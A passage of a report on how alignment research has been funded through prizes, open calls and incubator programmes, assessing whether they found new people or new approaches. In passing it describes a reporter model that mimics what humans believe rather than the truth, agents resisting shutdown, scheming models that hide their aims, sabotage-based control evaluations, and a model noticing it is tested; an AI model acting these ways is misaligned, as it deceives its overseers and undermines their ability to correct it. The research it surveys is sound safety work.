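| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The organisers closed the prize in 2019 and said the bottlenecks were its low prestige and the excessive time it took them. In the comments on the last *Announcement*, one entrant suggested that newcomers had given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The comments also include a claim that AI safety camps had been significantly more effective.

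Some of the money went to people who already had jobs in alignment. Scott Garrabrant, one of the MIRI researchers behind logical induction, won first prize in the first round for classifying the ways that pursuing a stand-in for a goal can go wrong. Mowshowitz and Slepnev report in *Announcement* that he and Abram Demski also won a joint first prize in the final round. Their entry explained problems that MIRI was already working on.

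Alexander Turner, who later led the work on activation steering, won the other first prize in that round. His method penalises an AI agent for actions that change how well it could achieve a range of other goals, to discourage it from causing side effects. Side effects were on the 2016 list of AI safety problems, but the method was new, and other researchers later tested and criticised it.

Turner had also won money in the previous round, for work he did in his spare time while his official research was on molecule design. He developed that entry for an application to an alignment research group and extended it for a statistics course, so he might well have done the work without a prize. But the contest did reward someone who had no alignment job.

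### Getting a model to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a much larger contest in early 2022. The center asked for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has internally.

In the Center's example, an AI operates a complicated vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor must account for the trick to predict the image correctly. The Center wanted to train a separate reporter that would use the predictor's knowledge to answer questions about what had really happened.

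This is difficult because people can only mark answers they can check. A reporter could get full marks by translating the predictor's knowledge into plain language (the Center calls this a direct translator) or by working out what a person watching the camera footage would believe (a human simulator). Both give the same answers when people understand what happened, but when the footage misleads people, the human simulator repeats their mistake.

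The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for training methods that survived every counterexample the Center had published. The prize was $5,000 for any method that forced the Center to think of a new counterexample, and $50,000 for one that the Center hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. A counterexample only had to describe a way the world could be, so the Center could test an idea without building anything.

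Sam Marks, who won the largest award in the first round, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond, and the screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, it takes about two thousandths of a second, too fast for the camera to catch.

The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator would give almost the same answers about both. A human simulator would report the diamond missing after the ninth and safe after the tenth. Penalising large changes in the answers when the predictor's internal state has barely changed should therefore favour the direct translator.

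The Center replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would hardly change its internal state but would reverse the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty would favour the human simulator. Requiring the predictor to represent the world more smoothly doesn't clearly solve the problem, because the world can change abruptly too. A slightly different push, for example, can leave a ball in a very different place a few seconds later. The Center couldn't find a definition of continuity that avoided these difficulties.

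### What 197 proposals added

*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, split between 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. No entry won $50,000, so apparently none met the Center's standard for a promising new idea.

Several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to the Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The Center had also underestimated how many entrants would have similar ideas. It grouped 29 successful entries under six strategies, and 16 of them used the same one, training a reporter whose answers would be useful to another AI. Only two strategies had a single entry, and one of those entries was Marks's. The Good–Turing estimate divides these two by the 29 entries, which gives about a 7% chance that another successful entry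 would have used a new strategy.

The Center may have encouraged this convergence. In its instructions, it explained which approaches it found promising and why better training data alone probably wouldn't work, so entrants who wanted to win $5,000 had a good reason to follow its advice. The long technical report they had to read first would also have made it harder to approach the problem in an unusual way.

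There is little sign that the entries changed the Alignment Research Center's direction. After the results, one of its researchers wrote that a simple trick probably wouldn't solve the problem, but he was drawing on about nine months of work. The Center later made a different problem central to its approach, which was how to formalise estimates that treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. This problem doesn't clearly come from any of the six strategies.

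### Contests with narrower questions

Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and others ran the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022. Entrants looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a criterion that a computer could largely check. In one winning task, models had to complete a famous quotation with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to write the familiar ending.

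The organisers received nearly 100 entries and awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, but no second prizes and no $100,000 grand prize. Google researchers then tested the eleven winning tasks on larger models and found that performance kept getting worse with size on only four. On six others, performance fell at first as models grew, then recovered. The contest produced useful examples, and in 2025 a team including Perez did related work on whether longer reasoning can make models worse. But the organisers had chosen the phenomenon themselves, so entrants were looking for more cases of it rather than for new ways to align a model.

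The AI Alignment Awards, a pair of contests that closed in 2023, offered up to $100,000 for work on each of two known problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. The other was how to build a useful AI agent that doesn't resist being shut down. The organisers received more than 100 entries and gave seven main prizes, the largest of about $16,000.

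The philosopher Elliott Thornley's winning entry is probably the closest an alignment prize has come to producing a new direction. He proposed training agents to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, while still preferring better outcomes when the timing is the same. Such an agent would have little reason to put effort into delaying a shutdown. Thornley has since developed the proposal in several papers, and he and his colleagues have trained small agents to behave this way in simple simulated worlds.

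Probably too few other researchers have taken up the idea for it to count as a surprising direction. MIRI had published work on the shutdown problem years earlier, and Thornley was already a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, in 2023. As with Turner, we can't tell whether the prize led to the idea or rewarded work that would have happened anyway.

### A contest with an automatic score

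The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, is a contest in abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. A computer can mark the answer immediately. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in 2025. The organisers also give awards for papers, and received 47 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

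One winning paper in 2024 was about test-time training, in which a network keeps learning from the examples in the puzzle it is solving. The top-scoring teams in 2024 and 2025 both used this method.

In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the top paper award for a network with only 7 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model. The network repeatedly revises its own answer, and it solved 45% of an older set of puzzles and 8% of a harder set. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu came third with a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from scratch on every puzzle and learns by searching for the puzzle's shortest description. It solved 20% of the older set and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card.

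Neither method would have won on its score. The winning team solved 24% of the harder puzzles, and by December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for a commercial model. Judges had to pick out the small networks, but the automatic score made this much easier. It showed that a network of 76,000 parameters had solved one puzzle in five, when a reviewer might reasonably have doubted that it could work at all. The Center had no such score in the ELK contest, only its own arguments about whether a strange method might work.

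The prize money probably didn't make these ideas possible. Jolicoeur-Martineau had a job at Samsung and built on another team's network. The contest gave researchers a shared problem, a score that others would believe and a reason to publish, and people who already had salaries could do the research.

An alignment funder could try something similar by training models with hidden faults and scoring entrants on how many they find. It could give a separate award for the most unusual method that does better than chance, even if it scores far below the winner. The methods might still fail on faults that nobody planted, so the contest would be better for finding ideas to test further than for deciding which ones work.

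### Did the prizes find people instead?

The Alignment Research Center could reply that new approaches weren't the main purpose of its contest. Holden Karnofsky, a member of the Center's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires". The Center also wrote in the rules that a major purpose was to help people start contributing, and that it wasn't trying to reward only new ideas.

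Several winners went on to do important work in alignment. One of them, Marks, was still at Harvard, where, according to his *Samuel Marks*, he studied a specialised area of number theory for his doctorate. He is a good example of the distant solver that Jeppesen and Lakhani described. MATS's *Sam Marks* lists him in its summer 2022 cohort, a few months after the contest. He now leads a team at Anthropic, and MATS's *Samuel Marks* lists detecting when language models lie among the team's problems, which is very close to the subject of the contest.

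Hoagy Cunningham, another winner, led one of the two teams that published on sparse autoencoders in 2023, and Adam Jermyn worked on Anthropic's version. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI when he won, later joined the Alignment Research Center and then led it. That is a very good result for a recruitment contest, although the Center might have hired him anyway, since he and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI.

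Two of the eight surprising ideas in the previous section therefore came from teams whose leaders had already won an alignment prize: Turner for steering and Cunningham for sparse autoencoders. But the AI Alignment Prize and the ELK contest together made more than 70 awards in a small field, so some winners would probably have done well later even without a prize. People who spend their evenings on a difficult alignment problem are already unusually interested in the subject, and several ELK winners, including researchers from DeepMind and MIRI, already worked on alignment.

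A better test would compare entrants who narrowly won $5,000 with those who narrowly missed it, as Howell and colleagues did with firms in the Air Force competitions. The Center acknowledges that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so luck probably decided some of the awards, which would make the comparison more useful. If the narrow losers were just as likely to end up in alignment jobs, the money itself had little effect, though the contest might still have helped both groups by giving them a problem to work on.

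The contest wasn't especially cheap, either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* notes that Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if his place on the board hadn't made him ineligible. He had little formal technical training and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. If each of the 197 proposals took that long, entrants did two to three years of full-time work, and the Center paid roughly $90,000 to $140,000 for each year of work. That is close to an ordinary research salary, not counting the time its staff spent judging.

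The $274,000 bought the Center nearly 200 attempts at the same problem, many by people it had never worked with, which a salary couldn't have done. That seems a reasonable use of the money for a funder that wants to find talented people it doesn't already know. There is much less evidence that prizes find new approaches. The best candidates are Thornley's proposal and Turner's work on side effects, and both addressed problems already on the field's lists.

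Prizes might do better at finding new approaches if they led to longer funding. A $20,000 award pays for a few months of work at most, and Marks had to find his next position elsewhere. A funder could instead offer the most original entrants a year or two of salary to work on anything they like, even a problem unrelated to the contest.

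## What open calls for alignment research asked for and selected

Unlike prizes, open calls can reach researchers who can't afford to work for months without pay. But the funder usually tells applicants what it wants, which may discourage someone whose idea doesn't fit. Alignment funders' requests have ranged from almost anything useful to a particular kind of experiment.

### Early calls

*Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) was one of the earliest and least restrictive calls. Christiano planned to give about $120,000 that year to independent researchers, usually at $10,000 a month for up to a year. He expected the money to go to topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or to people with unusual backgrounds. An application could be a single paragraph. He listed 20 questions that interested him but welcomed others, and one of the 20 was a request for plausible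 alignment failures that nobody had discussed yet.

Even so, Christiano expected to fund mostly areas he already understood, because he could judge those most easily. He had allocated $70,000 by August 2017. The three awards he named from his first round were $20,000 to Peter Scheyer and $10,000 each to Chris Pasek and Ryan Carey. Carey later helped develop a way to analyse an AI system's incentives using causal diagrams, but we can't establish whether the grant contributed.

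Christiano also offered unusual terms for renewal. At the end of a grant, a researcher could ask him what, in hindsight, he would have paid for the results, and sell him up to half of the credit. In his example, a researcher gets $60,000 for six months, he values her work at $300,000, and she sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000, which pays for the next stage. The arrangement is a prize for existing grantees that rewards later success, much like the optimal incentives in Manso's model. It depends on the funder being able to tell what the work was worth.

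In late 2021, Open Philanthropy offered far more money, up to $1 million over two years, for work on four topics. In its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that researchers would do better work on these topics if they understood the funder's background views about alignment risks. They may well be right, but teaching every applicant the same views is likely to produce projects that succeed or fail together.

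OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants followed in the winter of 2023–24. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who also finances Schmidt Sciences. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. One suggested topic was using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, a method OpenAI published on the day it announced the grants. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team about three months after applications closed and doesn't seem to have published an account of what the grants produced.

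### Open Philanthropy's 21 areas

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months through its 2025 call, and had more available if it received enough good proposals. Applicants started with a 300-word summary, could send as many as they liked, and could expect an answer within two weeks. The call encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics before.

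Of the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy starred eight as favourites and marked three as areas where it would be hard to please. It expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to work within it. It admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and didn't claim that the listed areas were the most important.

The areas varied widely in how much they left to the applicant. The table compares four of them, using the detailed guide in Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025).

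| Area | What the funder specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Control evaluations (favourite) | A contest in which one team tries to sabotage a task with an AI and another tries to stop it | The task and the safeguards |
| Alternatives to adversarial training (favourite) | The problem of preventing a single model's worst behaviour | The method |
| Finding feature representations (unmarked) | The problem of working out what a network represents, preferably without sparse autoencoders | The method |
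| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence (high bar) | The threats that the work should address | Nearly everything else |

Someone could easily propose a new method in the second or third of these areas. A funder can get new methods without a completely open call if it lists problems rather than techniques, as Project Hindsight's findings also suggest.

The list also shows how quickly a surprising direction can become familiar. Two years after the first proposal to use singular learning theory for alignment, Coefficient Giving listed a project related to that theory as an example in its learning theory area.

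### The moonshot area

Open Philanthropy justified the moonshot area much as people justify exploratory funding in general. It said that current directions might not advance far enough in time or might rest on confused assumptions, and that there might be valuable agendas it hadn't heard of. It therefore invited "entirely novel agendas" for aligning systems smarter than people.

Coefficient Giving wanted applicants with a strong record of research progress in a difficult field where feedback is scarce. Applicants had to argue that the central problems were tractable and that the work could get some feedback from the real world, and explain how their agenda would deal with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. These conditions are fair for a $5 million project, but someone with a half-formed idea could meet few of them.

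The funder expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for such people. These grants resemble the cheap first look that makes long shots more attractive in the portfolio models. But the money was mainly for writing a fuller proposal, talking to advisers and finding partners, and would cover a small pilot only in rare cases. When the grant ended, the funder would have a better description of the idea but perhaps no more evidence that it works.

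Coefficient Giving also warned that moonshots had failed to make clear progress, and that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It advised anyone considering moonshots alongside another area to choose the other area. This honest warning probably saved some people a wasted application, but it also gave a researcher with both a strange idea and a plan for a control evaluation good reason to pursue the latter. A low number of moonshot proposals would therefore be poor evidence of how many people had such ideas.

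We can't establish how much money the moonshot area received. Coefficient Giving lists individual grants in a public database, but it doesn't seem to have published a total for this call or a breakdown of the awards by area. Its overall figure for technical grants in 2025 doesn't help because it includes general support for established organisations such as Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy did publish a list of the successful proposals from its earlier call.

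### What Coefficient Giving has done since

The main obstacle after the 2025 call was a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team hoped to update and reopen the call, possibly permanently, according to its late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). But the team had only three grantmakers, who had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. The 2025 call was still closed in July 2026.

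The team plans more calls. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes fellowships in which junior grantmakers might draft a section of a call, usually after a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. That should produce a well-informed list of problems, but it can't identify approaches that are missing from the literature and that none of the experts has thought of.

Grantmakers also influence proposals directly. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) wrote that he spends most of his time at Coefficient Giving trying to get better proposals, for example by pitching research agendas to promising people. He recalls that Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 of computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in formal verification (proving mathematically that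 software meets its specification). They founded a company, Theorem, and told Mendel they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

This is unusually direct evidence of a counterfactual effect, although it comes from people with reason to be grateful. The grantmaker made a plan bigger, but formal verification is decades old, so the example doesn't show that the same method finds new approaches.

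Coefficient Giving's grants seem to depend heavily on whom it employs. A colleague of Mendel's commented on his post that the team would have made fewer grants for interpretability and theory without him, and that new grantmakers tend to open up new areas. In another comment, a critic of the funder wrote that it was capable of funding work on the hardest parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise such work. The critic had sent it a list of about ten people, many of whom were interested in a regranting programme. If the critic is right, giving a budget to a few of these people would do more for the moonshot area than advertising it again.

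Coefficient Giving has moved towards very large grants in 2026. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training for 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion for 2026, so the caution in its chief executive's March letter is out of date. Its largest AI safety grant to date, to a new research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million, four times what it planned to spend on the whole 2025 call.

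According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders include Murfet and Hoogland, so part of this money will probably go to expanding work on singular learning theory rather than to finding unexpected new approaches.

In a more exploratory grant, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, which gives a single enthusiast more power, somewhat as a golden ticket does.

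Coefficient Giving is also trying to reach people who don't read calls for proposals. For Project Tailwind, its call for founders, it is using talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. This could help, but scouts will tend to suggest people they already know.

### The Alignment Project, stage by stage

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute then chose among them in three steps:

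- Its staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101.
- They worked with the shortlisted applicants on their budgets, their plans and their explanations of how the research would help.
- Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

New partners, including OpenAI, added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and the average was about £450,000.

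An unusual idea was most likely to fail at the first step, which removed about seven in eight applications. The later steps removed four in ten of the rest. The institute offered its help after the first step, so an economist with a good idea but a poor grasp of alignment would have benefited only if the short application had already impressed the staff.

Innovation was one of five criteria at that point, and UK AISI doesn't say how much weight it carried. If all five counted equally, on a scale from 0 to 10, a very original proposal that scored 10 for innovation and 5 for everything else would average 6. A familiar one that scored 5 for innovation and 8 for everything else would average 7.4. The staff may have used their judgement to select some original proposals despite lower scores, but the criteria don't require it.

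The UK government says the 60 projects are in eight countries, while applications came from 42. Most of the applicants may have been in those eight countries, so the difference isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

The institute specified less than Open Philanthropy in one respect, because the research agenda it published for the fund was organised largely by academic discipline, with headings such as learning theory, cognitive science, and economics and game theory. Researchers could start from the tools they already had, which should have made it easier for them to switch to alignment. But the institute had already guessed that these fields would be useful, and the economists and learning theorists were responding to its invitation.

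UK AISI names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the winning projects. Its announcement doesn't give the number of projects in each field, but outsiders can count them from the full list of awards the institute has published.

### Tools from economics and physics

The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range of its awards, and two of them use tools from other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to produce a good result, such as auction rules that give bidders no reason to hide what they would pay. Information design is the study of what information to give those people.

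Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study what they call memory design. A developer can make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do to an employee, so developers may be able to influence AI systems in ways that wouldn't work on people. For example, a model that can't remember earlier tests might be less able to tell when someone is testing it.

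Memory design is the more promising part for an exploratory funder, because economists have had little reason to study agents whose memories somebody else can erase. Applying economics to alignment is an older idea. One of Christiano's 20 topics in 2017 was a version of the principal-agent problem, which economists use to study how to get good work from someone you can't fully supervise.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein, a physicist, and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. It treats training like the motion of an object that loses no energy to friction, so the object doesn't come to rest in the first valley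 it enters. The chance of finding the object in any given place follows a known probability distribution.

UK AISI says the team will test this method at a meaningful scale and find out whether the predictability gives developers practical control. The hope is to steer training towards a complex solution that does what the developer intended, and away from a simpler one that doesn't. The project is a good example of what an open call can bring in, since few alignment researchers would have thought to borrow from this area of physics.

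The project might also help developers build more capable models, because the team will test a change that could speed up training and improve performance. In 2017, Christiano restricted his grants to work that would advance alignment more than AI in general. The Alignment Project's five criteria don't include a similar condition, although staff may have considered it under relevance.

The third example is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it shouldn't pursue aims of its own. Bengio had published the proposal before the Alignment Project opened, so this grant supports an existing direction.

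All three projects have eminent leaders. The institute may have picked these three partly for publicity, in which case they aren't typical of the 60. But team capability was a criterion, and reviewers often find it easier to trust a strange idea from someone famous. It would be useful to know how many awards went to people without a well-known name or institution.

### A second round that didn't open

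By mid-August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute no longer expected to run the second round it had promised for the summer, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the fund's website. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and others from the alignment team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution. Their departure could have made a second round harder to run, but nobody seems to have said publicly that this was the cause.

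The change matters most to people from other fields, who are more likely to spend a year learning about alignment if they know a call will follow. A funder that runs a single call mostly gets ideas that people already had or could develop in a few weeks. A funder that cancels a promised round also makes its next promise less believable.

Some other funders run calls more regularly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Lightcone Commons, a new fund that aims to hold four rounds a year and expects to give $20 million in 2026. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. It takes general applications and uses a lighter version of the S-Process. Its first recommendations are due on 23 October. Schmidt Sciences has not yet published the total awarded through its 2026 calls.

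### New people or new approaches

The calls have probably brought new people into alignment. Bergemann, Morris and Silverstein became known for work in other subjects, and Mendel's colleague says many of the researchers he funded wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. The colleague was recruiting for the team at the time, so that estimate may be generous, but we would expect an offer of millions of dollars to attract people who had never worked on the problem.

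There is much less evidence that the calls have produced new approaches. Energy Conserving Descent and memory design are new to alignment, or nearly so, and as far as we can tell the institute hadn't asked for either by name, but it is too early to call either a surprising direction. The winners of the Alignment Project have had less than eight months since the announcement, so their lack of results isn't a bad sign. The lack of information about the earlier calls is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's grants are more than two years old and most of Open Philanthropy's 2025 projects should be finishing soon.

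An alignment funder could make it possible to compare winners with narrow losers, as in the Air Force study, by publishing four things, with names removed where necessary:

- the field, the topic area and a short description of the method for every proposal, including rejected ones;
- each reviewer's score before any discussion;
- what every applicant worked on over the next few years, and who paid for it;
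- an outside panel's view of whether the approach was new at the time of the call, and whether anyone else later used it.

The 41 shortlisted applicants that the Alignment Project did not fund would be a natural comparison group, but 101 projects are too few to detect a realistic difference in how often a new direction appears. If six of the 60 funded projects and two of the 41 others led to a new direction, the funded group would have about twice the rate, yet luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 29% of the time. Telling a 10% rate from a 5% rate reliably would require more than 400 projects in each group, so several funders would have to pool their records.

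They could learn about people much sooner. Anyone can already check how many of the 60 winners had published on alignment before they applied. Within two years, the institute could also find out how many of the 41 pursued their ideas without its money. If most of them did, the fund mainly expanded or sped up existing plans. If most of the newcomers among them went back to their old subjects, the winners are probably working on alignment because of the grants.

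## Programmes built to produce new research directions

An open call requires a proposal, but a programme can pay someone for a few months while they look for an idea. Most alignment programmes instead teach people to work on existing directions, and MATS, the largest mentioned so far, does this by design.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, described the programme in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Participants spent ten weeks with an established mentor and could apply to stay for another four months. MATS chose them to suit the mentors' preferences, not for their own research ideas, and mostly taught them scientific and engineering skills. As a result, most of them were better at extending research than at starting it. This kind of apprenticeship can still contribute to unexpected research, since MATS supported one of the researchers behind sparse autoencoders. But at least four organisations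 have deliberately tried to produce new directions.

### Five people and a strict test

In August 2022, Conjecture opened a three-month research incubator called Refine, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, thought none of the existing approaches would solve alignment and that the field needed many more people trying different ones. He gave five people a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Shimi mentored all five himself because he thought specialists would steer them towards their own topics.

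Shimi wanted each participant to leave with an agenda radically different from established ones. None of the five had one when he assessed the programme a few weeks after it ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two were pursuing ideas of their own that weren't radically different. One was still developing an idea, one had found a useful project in recruiting or supporting other researchers, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

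He gave three explanations. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by rationalists and effective altruists, overlapping communities that many alignment researchers come from, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He had selected too weakly for the traits the work required: wanting to start immediately, coping with independent research, generating ideas and learning from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these. He also thought he should have spent the early weeks surveying the field and having participants look for flaws in existing accounts of the alignment problem.

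All three are plausible, but five people are too few to show that anything went wrong. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. Even with a 30% chance each, they would all fail 17% of the time. People who later discussed Refine expected even a well-run programme to produce mostly variations on existing approaches, and thought three months was too short. One suggested asking experienced researchers whether the participants were heading towards a new direction. Conjecture had arranged for five such researchers to evaluate some of the work, but Shimi's retrospective doesn't give their individual verdicts.

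One participant's later work is another reason to doubt the score. In 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was one of the four people who proposed using singular learning theory for alignment, which is among the strongest examples of a surprising research direction. Refine may have had nothing to do with this, but even if it did, a test a few weeks after the programme was too early to include it.

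Shimi also came to doubt the goal. He argued that training people to find new directions avoids the hardest question, what has to be done to solve alignment, by leaving it to the next generation. He preferred to work on his own plan for answering that question, so Conjecture planned no second cohort. His argument is less persuasive for a funder, who usually has no such plan, and Shimi accepted that delegating the problem might be right for someone without one.

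### Researchers from other sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits the kind of people Refine failed to reach. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers from other fields with alignment researchers. In 2022, it paid 20 fellows $3,000 a month for 12 weeks, after a six-week reading group on AI risk. About five were philosophers, and most of the others came from physics, neuroscience and biology. PIBBSS had difficulty attracting people from law, political theory and sociology in both 2022 and 2023.

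The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because PIBBSS chose not to publish a detailed evaluation of the projects, partly because much of the work was unfinished. The organisers were disappointed by how little the fellows had written up. *Retrospective* (Ammann and Nešić, 2024) says that the next year each fellow submitted three progress reports and gave a public talk. The research output improved, but the new fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average, so the reports may not have caused the improvement.

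Some of the 2023 projects were unusual. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, looked for abilities that appear in groups of language models but not in single ones. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote about making AI developers liable for risks too large to insure, which is AI safety but not alignment research. In 2024, more fellows studied current AI systems, often within existing directions. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, examined which patterns in sparse autoencoders occur together, and the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich worked on singular learning theory. A mentor quoted by PIBBSS praised one result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is a good outcome for a newcomer but not a new direction. The organisers planned a better balance of topics for 2025.

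Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics is probably the best candidate for a new direction that PIBBSS supported. To accurately predict the output of a machine that switches between hidden states, a network has to track how likely each state is, given the output so far. Computational mechanics, which physicists developed decades ago, lets researchers calculate the geometric pattern these probabilities should form. Shai and Paul Riechers found that pattern in a network's activations. MATS has since offered projects under them that build on the discovery, so other people have begun to take up the approach.

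Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, considers this work a good example of how the organisation can help, but notes that the ideas were already relatively mature when it got involved. PIBBSS therefore seems to have developed an existing idea, which is useful but easier than producing a new one.

### Why the head of a rival programme paid for PIBBSS

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 through Manifund, although he thought the MATS portfolio was the better overall strategy for reducing AI risk. MATS supported about equal amounts of applied and basic research, and AI companies were already paying for much similar work. PIBBSS supported research that would probably fail but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than Kidd expected. His argument is essentially the same as in the ten-grant example, where a long shot can be the better choice once many projects in a known direction have money.

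Kidd also thought people who start new directions often need 12 to 24 months to develop, far longer than MATS gave them. But PIBBSS's fellowship lasts only three months, so this is mainly an argument for its separate longer-term affiliate programme. Kidd admitted he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. He worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability, and encouraged it to "embrace the weird".

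Ammann replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. She had seen many appealing theories lead nowhere because nobody could test them to find out what to do next. She wanted roughly 10–15% of fellows to work on machine learning experiments, and would start to worry above 20%. Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, thought Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from the industrial advances around them.

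This disagreement matters because the easiest theories to test are about current language models, which many researchers already study. If PIBBSS asks for early experiments, it will probably get more reliable work, but that work will also tend to resemble everyone else's. Computational mechanics avoided this problem because Shai and Riechers applied an unfamiliar theory to models that anyone could inspect.

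### A month with nothing to hand in

By contrast, Mateusz Bagiński, a 2024 PIBBSS fellow, required no output from participants in his seminar, AFFINE. It brought thirty people to a Czech country house from 28 April to 28 May 2026. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) put the cost at $179,520, about $6,000 per participant, which a private funder paid. Applicants needed strong technical skills or similar ability, but no knowledge of AI safety.

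The organisers believe that researchers still lack a satisfactory way to state the alignment problem. They think newcomers who need results within months choose an easier problem that they can state clearly. The organisers therefore wanted participants to understand the whole problem first. Visiting researchers gave talks and advice, but participants did most of the teaching, using an app to offer explanations of topics they knew.

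Participants in the AFFINE seminar didn't believe that nobody would judge them. AFFINE reports that they kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted, which it calls contrary to the point of the seminar. The organisers eventually told them directly that they were there for ambitious theory, and that nobody wanted work they could make much progress on in a month. The organisers think this worked but admit they can't measure it. Their best evidence is that participants kept filling whiteboards instead of writing papers.

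The participants may have had good reason to be suspicious. The organisers originally planned to choose about ten of them for another 11 months of funding, if they could raise the money. People hoping for a place will look for the selection criteria. In Manso's model, tolerating failure works only if researchers can count on continued support, which a one-month seminar can't promise.

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend AFFINE at an average of 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, and its effect on their long-term productivity at 8. None of these ratings measures whether anyone had a new idea. All five Refine participants also said they would highly recommend that programme, but it produced no new agendas.

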